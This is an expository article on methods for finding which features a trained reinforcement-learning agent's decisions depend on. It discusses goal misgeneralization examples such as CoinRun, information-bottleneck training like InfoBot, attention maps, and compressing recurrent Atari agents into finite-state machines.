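# Finding which features a learned agent's decisions depend on: bottlenecks, probes and their limits

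## What it means for a decision to depend on a feature

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment and acts in it. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. In most modern agents, the policy is a neural network. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of them, until the agent scores well, but this training produces no explanation of what the agent responds to. Researchers have two main families of methods for finding out. Bottleneck methods force the agent's information through a narrow channel so that researchers can examine what gets through. Probing methods train small classifiers, called probes, to predict features of the situation from the network's internal values.

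Designers usually train agents with reinforcement learning. They specify a reward, a number that the environment returns after each step, and the algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more probable. The reward determines what earns a high score, but not which properties of the situation the agent will base its decisions on. The best-known example comes from a video game called CoinRun.

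In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The program generates endless new levels, so memorising a route doesn't help. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agent received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still coped with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

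An agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident, so a raw count of coins needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, and their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with a moved coin. A policy that picked at random between running right and jumping right got it in 55.50%. They attributed the gap to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible, and their agent's reward hardly changed. This is about the most direct evidence behaviour can give that the coin did not matter. The results of Langosco and colleagues leave slightly more room for the coin to have mattered, because their agent missed it somewhat less often than they estimated a policy that cannot see it would.

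Since the agent was not following the coin, it could have been either moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. Yet the critic, the part of the same network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The agent's actions and the critic's estimates therefore depended on different features, even though both were learned in the same training run, and neither depended on the coin.

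### Two features that always agree

It is easiest to see why 200 million steps of correct reward did not fix this in a game with two objects. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built such a game in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A mouse searches for cheese in a maze that also contains a dish, and only the cheese earns reward. Suppose that in training the cheese always sits on the dish, and that the mouse has reached a fork.

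| Cheese lies to the | Dish lies to the | Occurs in training | "Turn towards the cheese" | "Turn towards the dish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | yes | left | left |
| right | right | yes | right | right |
| left | right | no | left | right |
| right | left | no | right | left |

Call the two features A and B, and let g be any rule that turns a feature's value into an action. If A(s) = B(s) in every training situation s, then g(A(s)) = g(B(s)) in all of them. The same actions lead to the same next situations and rewards, so g(A) and g(B) have the same expected score, whatever the reward function and however long training runs. Any rule h(A, B) that uses both features also gives the same actions as h(A, A) when A and B agree. These rules can choose different actions only in the bottom two rows of the table, where A and B differ.

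Two features are aliased if they coincide throughout the data. The term is borrowed from experimental design, where two effects are aliased if they can't be told apart because the design leaves out some combinations of conditions. Aliasing also happens in games that were not designed to produce it. In Pong, for example, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that an agent can learn to follow its opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

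A few separating cases may not be enough. Suppose a fraction α of training levels separate the features, and the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that goes by the wrong feature but is otherwise perfect then has an average score at most α below the best achievable. If one level in a thousand separates the features, the loss is at most 0.001, and imperfect training can easily fail to remove a loss that small. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this and then measure how large α needs to be. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, about 1% of separating levels was enough in the cheese-and-dish game, but it took around 10% in another game, where the cheese usually lay in one corner. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement from placing the coin at random in 2% of levels. A percentage that is enough in one game does not seem to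 be a safe guide for another.

When the features are perfectly aliased in training, an agent earns the same reward whichever one it follows. Which one it learns to follow depends on the network's built-in biases and partly on luck. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, apparently choosing colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) repeats the experiment in a smaller maze with 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sequence of levels. Most again preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many of the same agents chose the line and others chose the gem.

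Their explanation is that an agent may detect its goal through a single colour channel, so "colour or shape" was the wrong question. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and a yellow line appears in both the red and green grids. An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the green grid will treat a green line as its goal, while one that used the red grid will not. Across agents, the preference for green over red accounted for about half of the variation in the original gem-or-line choice (an R² of 0.56), so channel choice explains much of the behaviour, though some agents fit this pattern badly. In practice, an agent may rely on a feature that a person would not have thought to list.

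The remedy for aliasing is to build the missing rows of the table, and this can be done on a large scale. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, then tested them on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted, with about 90% accuracy, which object an agent would reach more often in the rest. Shape tended to matter more than colour in these agents, the reverse of the yellow-gem result. Since the more important feature can differ between agents, it is better to test for it than to guess.

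### Correlated, encoded, used

All the evidence so far comes from watching what agents do, and looking inside one requires a few more terms. A network computes its output in layers, and the numbers it produces along the way are its activations. A feature is a property of the situation, or of the agent's own plans, that can take different values. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where the feature "the number of empty targets" has the value one, two, three or four for each board.

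A feature can be related to an agent's decisions in three ways. It may be correlated with the action, so that knowing its value helps predict what the agent will do. It may be encoded, meaning that someone can decode its value from the activations, typically with a probe. Or it may be used, meaning that changing its internal representation changes what the agent does. A feature is decision-relevant if the agent uses it to choose its actions. A feature can be correlated with the action without being encoded, and encoded without being used, but people often infer use from correlation.

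A feature can correlate with an agent's decisions without being encoded in its network. Suppose an agent finds the yellow line using only the green grid. During training, the line's position in the red grid perfectly predicts where the agent will go. But if the network discards the red grid in its first layers, its later activations contain nothing that distinguishes a yellow line from a green one. This case is likely but not proven, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred which grids the agents used from their choices, not their activations. On the training images, a probe for the position of red would still succeed by reading green, because the probe is subject to the same aliasing as the agent. Only images that separate the two colours can show that red is missing.

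There is firmer evidence that a network can encode a feature without using it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always near the top right-hand corner. About halfway through, the network has 32,768 activations arranged in 128 grids, or channels. The researchers inspected these and found eleven channels that are active where the cheese is. They replaced the activations in those channels with ones recorded in another maze. This changed the agent's most probable action at a crucial junction in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the agent sometimes uses the cheese's position. In other mazes it heads for the corner even though the channels mark the cheese correctly,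 and putting in a cheese position far from the corner can leave its route unchanged. In those cases the network encodes the position but, at least in these channels, doesn't use it.

An agent can therefore use a feature in some situations and not in others, so it would be wrong to say without qualification that this network uses the cheese's position, or that it doesn't. A network cannot rely on information that its activations do not carry. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) makes this point about language models: being able to extract a feature from the activations is necessary, but not sufficient, for the model to use it. A failed probe does little by itself to rule out use, because a different kind of classifier might have succeeded.

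### Measuring how much one thing tells about another

Correlation and encoding come in degrees, and information theory provides the units. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time has −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits: there is less to find out, since "heads" is usually right.

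Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains in X, on average, once Y is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in another room and a witness reports the result, correctly 90% of the time whichever side came up. Before the report the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards it is that of the biased coin, 0.47 bits, so the report carries about 0.53 bits. Replace the coin with a feature and the report with the agent's action, and the same formula measures how closely the two go together. Replace the report with the activations, and it measures how much about the feature is there for any probe to find, however powerful.

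The third quantity compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P ‖ Q) is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes that follow P with a code designed for Q. It is zero only when P and Q are the same, and infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that P allows. Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands on one side with probability 0.9. Then D(P ‖ Q) = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.74 bits, while D(Q ‖ P) ≈ 0.53 bits. Because the order matters, the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. A policy assigns probabilities to actions, so the divergence can measure how far one policy departs from another. Brown and Young use it to score predictions of their agents' choices against the actual choices.

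The two 0.53 figures match because mutual information equals the average divergence between what one should believe about X after seeing Y and before seeing it. The witness's report shifts a listener's probabilities from those of the fair coin to those of a 90% coin, in one direction or the other, and the divergence is 0.53 bits either way.

None of these measures can distinguish aliased features. If A and B agree throughout the data, they have the same mutual information with the action and with every activation. An agent can also use a feature that, taken alone, has no mutual information with the action. For example, an agent might press a button when exactly one of two lamps is lit, and not otherwise, with each lamp lit independently half the time. Knowing the state of one lamp then gives 0 bits about the action and knowing both gives the full bit, but switching either lamp always changes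 what the agent does.

### The order of work

An investigation therefore starts with a list of candidate features, which should include any that can't be told apart from the obvious candidate in the training data. Where possible, the list should describe features in terms of the agent's actual input, such as a colour channel rather than just "colour". The investigator then either compresses the information that can reach the decision and sees what survives, or probes the activations by training classifiers on them. The next step is to check the interpretation of the result on cases where the candidate and its rivals take different values. After that, the investigator intervenes by changing the activations or the input, and compares the agent's behaviour with a prediction made beforehand.

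The last step is to decide what can be concluded from an intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates causal relevance from causal role. If altering a component changes the behaviour, the component matters, but several accounts of what it does may still be possible. Other parts of the network can also compensate for damage, so the measured effect reflects their response as well as the alteration itself. Hu and colleagues do not treat their principles as a fixed sequence, and in practice investigators return to earlier steps. If an intervention leaves the action unchanged, the investigator has to ask whether the agent keeps a second copy of the feature elsewhere or uses the feature only in other situations, or whether the list of candidate features omitted the right one.

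## Training an agent under an information limit

An agent trained with no penalty for using information can let any detail of its observations influence its actions. If training instead deducts a little reward for every bit of information that reaches the decision, the agent will tend to stop using information that adds less reward than the penalty removes. Whatever it still uses is a good candidate for a decision-relevant feature.

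The method comes from data compression. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to keep only the relevant part of a signal. A transcript of a speech needs far fewer bits than the sound recording. It keeps everything for a reader who wants the words, but very little for one who wants to know who was speaking. Relevance therefore has to refer to a second variable. Call the signal X, the variable of interest Y and the compressed signal Z. The information bottleneck is the rule p(z | x), possibly a random one, that maximises

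I(Z; Y) − β I(Z; X).

The first term is the information Z contains about Y, the second is the information Z retains about X, and β is the penalty per retained bit. As β rises, Z tends to lose the details that help least in predicting Y first. Z can never contain more information about Y than it retains about X, so when β is 1 or more, no Z scores higher than one that retains nothing. Tishby and colleagues attach β to the first term instead, so a large β preserves fine detail in their paper but causes heavy compression in most later work on agents.

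### A price on the goal

An agent has a reward to earn instead of a Y to predict. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, therefore put expected reward in the first term, and in the second they charged for only one input, the goal. Each episode in their tasks has a goal G, such as the location of a target square. The agent receives G together with the current state S and chooses an action A. Training maximises

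E[r] − β I(A; G | S).

Here E[r] is the expected reward under the agent's policy π(A | S, G). I(A; G | S) is the information the goal gives about the action when the state is already known, averaged over the states the agent visits. The positive number β sets how much reward each bit of goal information must add to be worth using. The objective does not penalize the use of information about the state.

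To see where the charge falls, average the policy over all goals, weighting each goal g by its probability p(g):

π₀(A | S) = Σ p(g) π(A | S, g).

Goyal and colleagues call π₀ the default policy. It gives the action probabilities that an observer would assign without knowing the goal, and the agent never acts on it directly. Mutual information is an average divergence, as in the example of the witness and the coin, so

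I(A; G | S) = E[D(π(A | S, G) ‖ π₀(A | S))].

A researcher can measure the information penalty at each state. It is zero wherever the agent would act the same way for every goal. Goyal and colleagues call the states where the policy departs from its default "decision states".

In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) in effect built a default policy and let it act when they trained a simulated robot arm without the written instruction that names the task. On ten tasks that share one scene, success fell from 95.8% to 9.2%, about what the robot would get by picking a task at random. On three other sets of tasks, where the scene largely reveals the task, success fell by at most 11.2 percentage points.

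### The T-maze, worked through

Goyal and colleagues explain decision states with a T-shaped maze small enough to solve exactly. The agent starts at the foot of a corridor, walks to a junction and turns left or right, which ends the episode. The two goals, "left" and "right", are equally likely. The agent gets a reward of 1 for the correct turn and 0 for the wrong one.

In the corridor both goals call for a step forward, so the policy equals its default and the goal carries 0 bits. At the junction, let p be the probability of turning correctly. By symmetry the default is fifty-fifty, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the goal reduces this to h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), so the quantity to maximise is

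p − β (1 − h(p)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives log₂(p / (1 − p)) = 1/β, and therefore

p = 1 / (1 + 2^(−1/β)).

| Price per bit, β | Best probability of turning correctly | Bits of goal information used | Reward minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

An agent that always turned correctly would use the full bit. At β = 0.25 it would score 0.75, slightly less than the 0.77 scored by an agent that makes occasional mistakes. The optimal agent makes some mistakes at any positive β.

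The number of bits also depends on the reward for a correct turn. If that reward is R instead of 1, R/β replaces 1/β in the formula. At β = 0.25 and R = 0.1, the agent turns correctly 57% of the time and uses about 0.01 bits. A feature can thus make a real difference to the reward and still have almost no effect on the agent's decisions, because that difference is small compared with β.

The maze formula is a special case of a more general one. Tishby and colleagues show that when the measure of inaccuracy is fixed in advance, the best compression gives each code a probability proportional to its overall frequency times an exponential function of its inaccuracy. Pei and Hou (2019), in *Learning Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the counterpart for agents, with expected value in place of inaccuracy and a penalty on information kept about the entire observation. In the maze,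 the formula multiplies the default probability of each turn by 2^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

### Why training uses a bound

With two goals, the default policy is easy to compute by averaging over them. A larger task may have too many goals to average over, or infinitely many, and the designers may not know how often each occurs. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same obstacle when the penalty applies to information about the whole state, because the average would have to cover every state.

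Goyal and colleagues get around this in two steps. They first split the policy into two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the state and the goal and samples a code Z from p_enc(Z | S, G). The decoder takes the state and the code and gives the action probabilities p_dec(A | S, Z). The goal can affect the action only through Z, and the decoder cannot add information about the goal, so I(A; G | S) ≤ I(Z; G | S). Penalizing the information Z carries about the goal therefore limits how much of it reaches the action.

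Computing I(Z; G | S) would still require the encoder's average over all goals, p(Z | S). The second step replaces that average with a fixed distribution q, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The replacement can only increase the charge, because

E[D(p_enc(Z | S, G) ‖ q(Z))] = I(Z; G | S) + E[D(p(Z | S) ‖ q(Z))]

and a divergence is never negative. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times the left-hand side, which needs only the current state and goal. This is the variational bound. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) proves a similar inequality directly for actions: the average divergence of a policy from any default policy whatever is at least the information between state and action.

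The last term of the equation is the amount by which the penalty exceeds the information the code carries about the goal. If an encoder produced a Gaussian centred on 1 for every goal, its code would carry no information about the goal, but the penalty would still be 0.72 bits at every step. A penalty close to zero therefore means that the goal has little influence on the action on average. A large penalty is weaker evidence that the goal matters, because it may partly reflect a poor match between the code and q.

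### What the InfoBot agents learned

Goyal and colleagues tested their method in grid mazes where the agent sees only a small area around itself and earns a reward only for reaching the target. The goal input was the target's position relative to the agent. After training in mazes of two rooms, the penalised agent solved mazes of ten small rooms almost every time, while an ordinary agent with the same goal input solved under 50% of them.

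In a second task, FindObj, the agent starts in the middle room of nine and must reach an object in one of the outer rooms. The researchers trained agents in rooms of 3 by 3 squares and tested them in larger ones.

| Agent | Success in 5-by-5 rooms | Success in 8-by-8 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with goal input | 56% | 36% |
| InfoBot's encoder and decoder, β = 0 | 44% | 24% |
| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |

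The agent in the middle row has the same architecture as InfoBot but is trained without the information penalty, and it does worse than the ordinary agent. So the gain comes from the penalty rather than the extra networks. The reported gain is probably somewhat inflated, since Goyal and colleagues tried five values of β in each environment and reported the one that gave the most improvement.

The agents' behaviour helps to explain the result. In the chains of rooms, the penalised agent learned to follow the walls. In FindObj it kept to the centres of the rooms and went straight from doorway to doorway, looking into each room for the object. Both habits work for many target positions and in larger mazes.

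Goyal and colleagues also used decision states to help new agents explore. They froze an encoder trained on two-room mazes and gave new agents a bonus for visiting states with a high divergence, reduced for states they had often visited. In five-room mazes, these agents succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 54% for the best rival method, which gave a bonus for observations that are hard to predict. Agents with only the visit-count bonus never succeeded. In three-room mazes, the rівal methods did slightly better, succeeding 95% of the time compared with 90%. The divergence evidently identifies places worth visiting, although this doesn't prove that the goal changes the action at each of them.

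### A separate price on each feature

InfoBot shows where the goal matters, but not which properties of the state matter, because the state is free. A single charge on the whole observation doesn't settle this either, since it gives a total without showing where the bits came from. The distributed information bottleneck solves the problem by giving each feature its own encoder and its own charge. In the version of Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*, training minimises

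prediction error + β Σ D(p(uᵢ | xᵢ) ‖ r(uᵢ)),

where xᵢ is the value of feature i, uᵢ is its noisy code and r is a fixed Gaussian. The sum runs over the features. No encoder sees any feature but its own, so each charge belongs to one feature. A further network then combines the codes, in as complicated a way as it needs to.

In one of their examples, a model uses twelve facts about the date, time and weather to predict how many bicycles people will rent. With 2 bits in total, the model mainly separated commuting hours, the middle of the night and the rest of the day, and partly separated hot from cold. It did not use the season or whether it was a working day. At 4 bits, it used whether it was a working day, separated the morning commute from the evening one, and was already about as accurate as standard models that don't let features interact. It separated winter from the other seasons only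 at 8 to 16 bits.

Murphy and Bassett worked with tables of data rather than agents. For an agent, reward would replace prediction accuracy, and the method should then be able to find features that are useful only in combination. For example, the agent that has to press a button when exactly one of two lamps is lit might earn 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. Guessing earns 0.5 on average. Full information about one lamp takes 1 bit and doesn't raise the reward, but full information about both takes 2 bits and raises it to 1. This is better than guessing if the penalty for information is less than 0.25 per bit. Murphy and Bassett later tried the method on a Boolean circuit in *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning* (2023), and it identified the groups of inputs that carry the most information about the output.

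Aliased features remain a problem. If the cheese always lies on the dish, a code for the cheese's position makes a second code for the dish's position redundant. The solution that uses the fewest bits can then encode one position and give the other 0 bits. A feature with 0 bits may therefore be redundant rather than irrelevant, and a different training run might have kept it and dropped the other.

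A simpler scheme keeps or drops each feature whole. *Drop-Bottleneck* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) deletes feature i at random with a learned probability pᵢ and adds a penalty of roughly Σ H(Xᵢ)(1 − pᵢ). A feature with 3 bits of entropy that is kept a third of the time therefore adds 1 bit to the penalty. After training, the method keeps only the features with a drop probability below one half, which gives a definite list. But these features are the outputs of another learned network, so someone still has to work out what each one means. The paper also used the result to reward exploration, not as the agent's own representation of its situation.

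### Limiting where an agent looks

A limit on information can be built into an agent's architecture instead of being added as a penalty during training. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built agents for 57 Atari games that receive the screen only through an attention mechanism. A vision network first turns the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 positions and computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each position. Another network, which holds the agent's memory of the game, produces four queries. For each query, the mechanism compares the query with the key at every position, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. The network that selects actions receives the four averages and no other view of the screen.

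An average over the whole grid would mix information from every location, so the agent does better if it concentrates its attention weights on a few places. Overlaying the weights on the screen gives a map of where the agent is looking. The limit did not hurt performance overall. The agent's median score, scaled to human play, was 407%, compared with 285% for the better of two agents without attention.

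Mott and colleagues checked these maps in two ways. In four games they set every weight below a tenth of the maximum to zero, and the agents still scored about as well, so they were mostly using the bright regions. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they also pasted a fish into the image at a time and place where no fish appears in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the image, so the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is only one example, but it is an intervention, and it shows the agent responding to the fish and not just to the game's usual timing.

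The maps are less informative about what the agent sees in a place. A bright patch over a fish doesn't show whether the agent depends on the fish's position, speed or shape. Some bright patches contain no object. For example, in Breakout, a game of hitting a ball with a paddle, the agent attends to a point on the ball's path and moves when the ball gets there. The vision network also combines neighbouring parts of the screen and retains information from earlier frames, so information at one grid position may have come from somewhere else. In Ms. Pac-Man, attention to the region around the player mainly affected the choice of action, while attention along possible future routes affected the estimate of future reward.

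### Choosing the price

A single value of β gives a single compromise between reward and information. Varying β is more useful because it shows the order in which features disappear. Murphy and Bassett do this in one training run. They start with β near zero, so that the model can learn the task, and raise it steadily until no information is left. Another option is to train a separate model for each value, as Murphy (2026) does with image classifiers in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*. This takes far more computation, but gives each model time to settle at its value of β.

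Changing the information penalty also changes how an agent behaves, and so which situations it encounters. In a single sweep of the penalty, a feature may therefore drop out simply because the agent no longer reaches situations where that feature would matter.

Training can also start with heavy compression and then relax it. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proves an upper limit on the error in an agent's estimates of future reward. The limit is proportional to the sum of two parts, one from incomplete learning and one from compression. Rosas proposes allowing more detail once the learning part has fallen to the size of the compression part, because further practice at the same level of detail would then bring little improvement. The method also penalizes information about states and actions separately, so it can show which of the two a task needs.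 Rosas tested it on small problems whose states and actions fit in a table.

If the penalty on information is too high, the agent keeps losing reward however long it trains. *Rate-Constrained Remote Contextual Bandits* (2022) considers agents that see a situation and make one choice. If the penalty holds their information below what the best policy needs, their total lost reward grows in proportion to the number of choices. For example, at β = 0.25 the T-maze agent will keep taking the wrong turn about 6% of the time.

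A good value of β for one task can't be carried over to another. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Goyal and colleagues tried values from 0.005 to 0.9 in their mazes, while Chen and colleagues found that a β of 0.00000004 was enough to ruin some of their robot's skills. Goyal and colleagues chose the β that gave the best test score, which is sensible for building a good agent, but examining the whole range of values is more informative for finding out what an agent depends on.

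### What a number of bits leaves open

One bit of information about a feature can answer a yes-or-no question or partly distinguish among several values. Murphy and Bassett give the example of a feature with four equally likely values, a, b, c and d. One bit could separate a and b from c and d without distinguishing the values within each pair. It could also make every value partly confusable with the others, so that no two are identical or fully distinct. Their bicycle model learned a code of this second kind for the days of the week, with the clearest contrast between weekdays and weekends. They warn that it is easy to read too much into such codes, which show what the model can tell apart but not how it uses the difference.

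Murphy's image classifiers show how much work it can take to find out what a message means after measuring how much information it carries. These networks cut an image into patches and exchange information between patches through 36 attention heads. Murphy penalized the information each head passes on. At β = 10, only one head still passed on any information, and for 99% of patches its message carried less than 0.5 nats (0.72 bits). The images with the strongest messages suggested that the head was marking patches that recur elsewhere in the image. To test this, Murphy copied a patch to 4, 16 and then 64 other places in the same image, and the head's message shifted further each time. One head in a network trained at β = 4 showed no such response, and the amount of information it passed on per patch did not show what it was doing instead.

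An average can also hide a rare but complete change of behaviour. Suppose one goal in a thousand makes the agent do the opposite of what it does for the others. The goal then carries only about 0.011 bits on average, and at β = 0.25 the penalty is less than 0.003, but the divergence for that one goal is about 10 bits. The largest divergences are therefore worth checking as well as the average, though they can only reveal rare cases that are in the data.

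A feature can also pass through the bottleneck because it predicts success without contributing to it. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) gives the example of a drug trial in which healthier patients choose to take the drug. A bottleneck will keep the patients' health because it predicts the outcome, even though their health does not show what the drug does. Similarly, limiting information would not necessarily stop the Pong agent from following its opponent's paddle if the paddle's position can be used to predict the ball's.

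### A different agent

The information penalty changes the agent that it helps to explain. In the T-maze, an agent trained without the penalty would always turn correctly, while one trained at β = 1 turns the wrong way a third of the time. Adding bottlenecks can have an effect even without a penalty. Murphy's classifiers with bottlenecks and β = 0 still scored about one percentage point below the unmodified network.

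Chen and colleagues' robot arm experiments give the clearest warning that some information limits can harm performance. Their standard policy compresses the 256 pieces of visual information from each camera, called tokens, into 48, and the written instruction influences what those 48 contain. This fixed limit raised average success from 83.2% to 97.0%. When they added a variational penalty on each token, success on the ten tasks that share a scene fell from 95.8% to 33.0%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the penalty pulling every token towards the same Gaussian, whatever the instruction. Swapping one instruction for another changed the visual code by 49.7% without the penalty, but by only 13.6% with it.

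In a version that passed on all 256 tokens, a classifier could tell from the penalised code which of the ten tasks the robot had to do with 99.9% accuracy, but the robot completed the task only 33.6% of the time. The penalty had preserved the task's identity but removed visual detail needed to carry it out. Anyone studying the penalised robot to learn what the original one looked at would have missed that detail.

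If the penalised agent is the one people will use, the measurements describe the right agent. For an agent that already exists, the bottleneck has to go in after training, and Murphy warns that the network then runs under conditions it wasn't trained under.

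## Compressing an agent that is already trained

A bottleneck disrupts a trained network less if it is first trained to reproduce the activations at the point where it will be inserted. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) used this idea to turn agents with a memory into finite-state machines. A finite-state machine has a limited set of states and a table that gives the next state for each pair of state and observation. If the machine is small enough, a person can tell from it what the agent remembers and reacts to.

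Their agents are recurrent networks. At each step, such a network turns the observation into a list of numbers, f, and combines f with another list, h, which is its memory of earlier steps. The result is the new memory, and the network chooses its action from that. Koul and colleagues first tried training agents whose f and h could take only a few values from the start, but these agents did not reach good scores on Atari games. Compressing ordinary trained agents worked much better. The procedure, quantised bottleneck insertion, has six steps:

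1. Run the trained agent and record f and h at every step. For the Atari games, the researchers let the agent play normally for a while and then replaced about 30% of its actions with random ones, to get more varied data.
2. Train one autoencoder on the recorded f and another on the recorded h. An autoencoder is a network that passes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. In these autoencoders, every unit of the middle layer has to be −1, 0 or 1.
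3. Insert both autoencoders into the agent, so that f and h pass through them at every step. If they rebuilt their inputs perfectly, the agent would behave exactly as before.
4. If the score has dropped, fine-tune the combined network to give the same action probabilities as the original agent. This was more stable than training it to copy only the chosen action.
5. Run the compressed agent and list every distinct memory code and observation code that occurs. The memory codes are the machine's states and the observation codes are its symbols. Record which state follows each pair of state and symbol, and which action goes with each state.
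6. Minimise the machine by merging states that lead to the same actions whatever symbols come next. Then merge symbols that have the same effect in every state.

In the second step, rounding a number to −1, 0 or 1 gives the training algorithm no slope to follow, so the algorithm calculates its adjustments as if rounding left the number unchanged. Before rounding, each unit applies the function 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat around x = 0. With an ordinary tanh, few inputs would end up close enough to 0 to round to it.

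### Tests with known answers

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on tasks where they knew the correct machine. In each task, the environment is in one of four hidden modes, and the agent has to pick the action that matches the current mode. In the version called Amnesia, the current observation reveals the mode, so the agent doesn't need memory. In Blind, the observations are pure noise, but the modes follow a fixed sequence, so the agent has to count steps. In Tracker, the observation reveals a mode only when it begins, so the agent has to remember the mode and count how long it lasts.

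The extracted machines had 4 states and 4 symbols for Amnesia, 10 states and 1 symbol for Blind, and 10 states and 4 symbols for Tracker. They matched the correct machines in 11 of 12 trials with different bottleneck sizes. The exception was Tracker with the smallest bottlenecks, where the compressed agent was 98% accurate and its machine had 50 states instead of 10. Inserting either bottleneck alone did no harm, so the errors of the two must have added up. Something similar happened with networks trained to recognise strings of zeros and ones that obey a rule. For one rule, a machine with 96% accuracy had 115 states, while a larger bottleneck gave the correct 4. A large machine may therefore result from slightly faulty compression rather than a complicated agent.

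### Six Atari games

The researchers then compressed agents for six Atari games, using four combinations of bottleneck sizes for each.

| Game | Original score | Score after compression | States after minimising | Observation symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
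| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The smallest memory bottleneck had 64 three-valued units, which allows 3⁶⁴ (about 3 × 10³⁰) combinations. The Pong agent used fewer than 400 of them, and minimising the machine reduced these to 3 states, one for each action, with 10 observation symbols. Each symbol leads to the same state whatever the previous state was, so the machine gets the full score of 21 without any memory, by mapping each symbol to an action. Koul and colleagues left open what the ten symbols mean.

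In Freeway and Bowling there is only one symbol, so the machine cannot react to the screen. The Freeway agent always moves up. The Bowling agent performs an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop, which is hard to notice by watching it play. These two results are stronger than the one for Pong, because the machines had only one symbol even before minimisation and neither agent needed fine-tuning. The bottleneck had in effect replaced the screen's contribution with a constant, and the score stayed the same.

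### Why a low average error is not enough

The compressed Breakout agent lost about half its score. Koul and colleagues found that it failed to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The game continues only after this button press, so the agent waited until time ran out. They attribute the loss in Space Invaders to the same kind of problem, poor reconstruction in rare parts of the game.

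The autoencoders learn by minimising the average reconstruction error over all recorded steps. If a situation comes up once in 10,000 steps and the autoencoder rebuilds it 100 times worse than usual, the average error rises by only about 1%. But an agent that gets stuck there loses all the reward that would have followed. Fine-tuning has the same weakness, because it also averages over recorded steps. It raised the Breakout score from 25–85 to around 400 without restoring the missing button press. The random actions in the recordings may have made the problem worse, since an agent that often acts at random probably clears the board less frequently.

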